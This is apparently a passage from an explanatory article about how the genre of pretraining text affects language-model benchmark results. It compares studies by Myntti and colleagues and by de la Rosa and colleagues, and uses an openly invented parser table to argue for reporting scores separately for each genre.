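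One of the nine benchmarks, MMLU, covers 57 subjects from anatomy to US politics. In the first column of scores below, each benchmark counts once, which is the method Myntti and colleagues prefer. In the second, each MMLU subject counts as a separate test, so MMLU dominates the score.

| Training text | Average, benchmarks equal | Average, MMLU subjects separate |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that are both how-to and informational | 46.5 | 31.5 |
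| Unfiltered mixture | 45.7 | 32.8 |
| Descriptions of people and things | 45.2 | 33.0 |
| Opinion, including reviews | 44.7 | 31.8 |
| How-to guides and recipes | 44.7 | 29.4 |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 44.1 | 29.7 |
| Informational pages | 43.7 | 33.4 |
| Forum discussions | 43.1 | 29.8 |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2 | 30.4 |
| News | 41.8 | 30.5 |
| Advertising and commercial pages | 39.3 | 27.7 |
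| Machine-translated pages | 37.4 | 28.1 |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8 | 27.1 |

In the first column, news ranks tenth of 13, behind forum posts and transcribed speech. It trails the mixture by four points, a large gap given that the mixture model had gained fewer than 12 points since its first checkpoint, at two billion tokens. Opinion text ranks fourth, nearly tied with how-to guides, which surprised Myntti and colleagues because reviews and opinion blogs aren't usually considered high-quality text. The mixture beat every individual genre, but pages the program had labelled as both how-to and informational beat the mixture.

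In the second column, news rises to sixth, above how-to guides and narrative, and two kinds of informational text overtake the mixture. News articles cover politics, business and science, which are also MMLU subjects. News alone is worse than a mixture either way, but whether it is among the worst genres depends on how one averages.

The benchmarks favour some genres in other ways. The model trained on how-to guides did best on a test of physical common sense, and the one trained on narrative did well on questions about social situations. None of the nine tests involves writing verse, so the model trained on lyrics had no chance to do well. None involves writing or summarising a news story, either. Myntti and colleagues also warn that copies of benchmark questions on the web could have ended up in particular genres. Each score comes from a single training run of a small model, so gaps of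 a few tenths of a point mean little.

*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), a Norwegian study, seems to contradict Myntti and colleagues. It found that adding newspapers and books tended to improve a model, while adding fiction seemed to harm it. The team took a seven-billion-parameter model already trained on 40 billion words of mixed text and continued its training separately on nine collections, one of which held nine billion words of newspapers. Extra training alone can't explain the improvement, because the model trained further on fiction had it too. But the 28 test tasks included summarization, and the quiz questions came partly from Norway's national broadcaster, so newspapers may have suited these tests better than they suited Myntti and colleagues' benchmarks.

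The more important difference is that the Norwegian model was trained on newspapers along with varied other text, while Myntti and colleagues' news model was trained only on news. News can be useful in a mix even if it works poorly alone. A mix also did best in their combination experiments, where the top model was trained on equal parts how-to guides, descriptions, opinion and pages that are both how-to and informational. It averaged 47.5 with the benchmarks counted equally. Without the opinion text the average fell to 46.6, and adding narrative, which includes news, lowered it slightly, to 47.2. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text by topic and format, and found that changing the proportions improved performance on later tasks, with or without a quality filter. Filters that treat news as a model of good writing don't take these proportions into account.

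### What a report by genre would show

The table below uses invented figures to compare two parsers. Each parser's score is the percentage of words it linked and labelled correctly, and the last column shows how often a second trained annotator agreed with the reference.

| Test text | Parser A | Parser B | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 95 | 91 | 96 |
| Contracts | 92 | 88 | 93 |
| Fiction | 88 | 86 | 94 |
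| Forum posts | 81 | 85 | 92 |
| Reviews | 79 | 85 | 91 |
| Average | 87 | 87 | 93 |

Parser A is clearly better on news, but the two parsers tie on the average. Neither figure helps a shop that wants to analyse its customers' reviews, where A makes 21 errors per 100 words and B makes 15, or a law firm that wants to analyse contracts, where A makes 8 and B makes 12. A company whose text is 80% reviews and 20% contracts can weight the scores for those two kinds of text, which gives 81.6 for A and 85.6 for B.

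The annotator column shows where more work could improve A. On contracts, A is within a point of the second annotator, so most of its remaining errors may be matters on which people disagree too. On reviews, it is 12 points behind. Without that column, a reader might attribute A's errors on reviews to messy text. The human scores in Miller and colleagues' study served the same purpose by showing that the questions about Amazon reviews were only slightly harder for people.

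Separate rows for each genre also expose shortcuts. A summarizer that copies the opening sentences would score very well on news and poorly on reviews, but an average would only make it look mediocre.

Reporting scores by genre has drawbacks. It seldom produces a single winner, and it lets researchers emphasize whichever genre favors their system, so the list of genres should be fixed before anyone sees the results. Scores from small samples are also noisy. If a parser gets 85% of 2,000 words right, the margin of error is about 1.6 points either way, even on the generous assumption that errors are independent of each other. With 20,000 words it is about half a point. The six-point gap between the two parsers on reviews would therefore exceed the noise even in a small test set, but the two-point gap on fiction would need a larger one.
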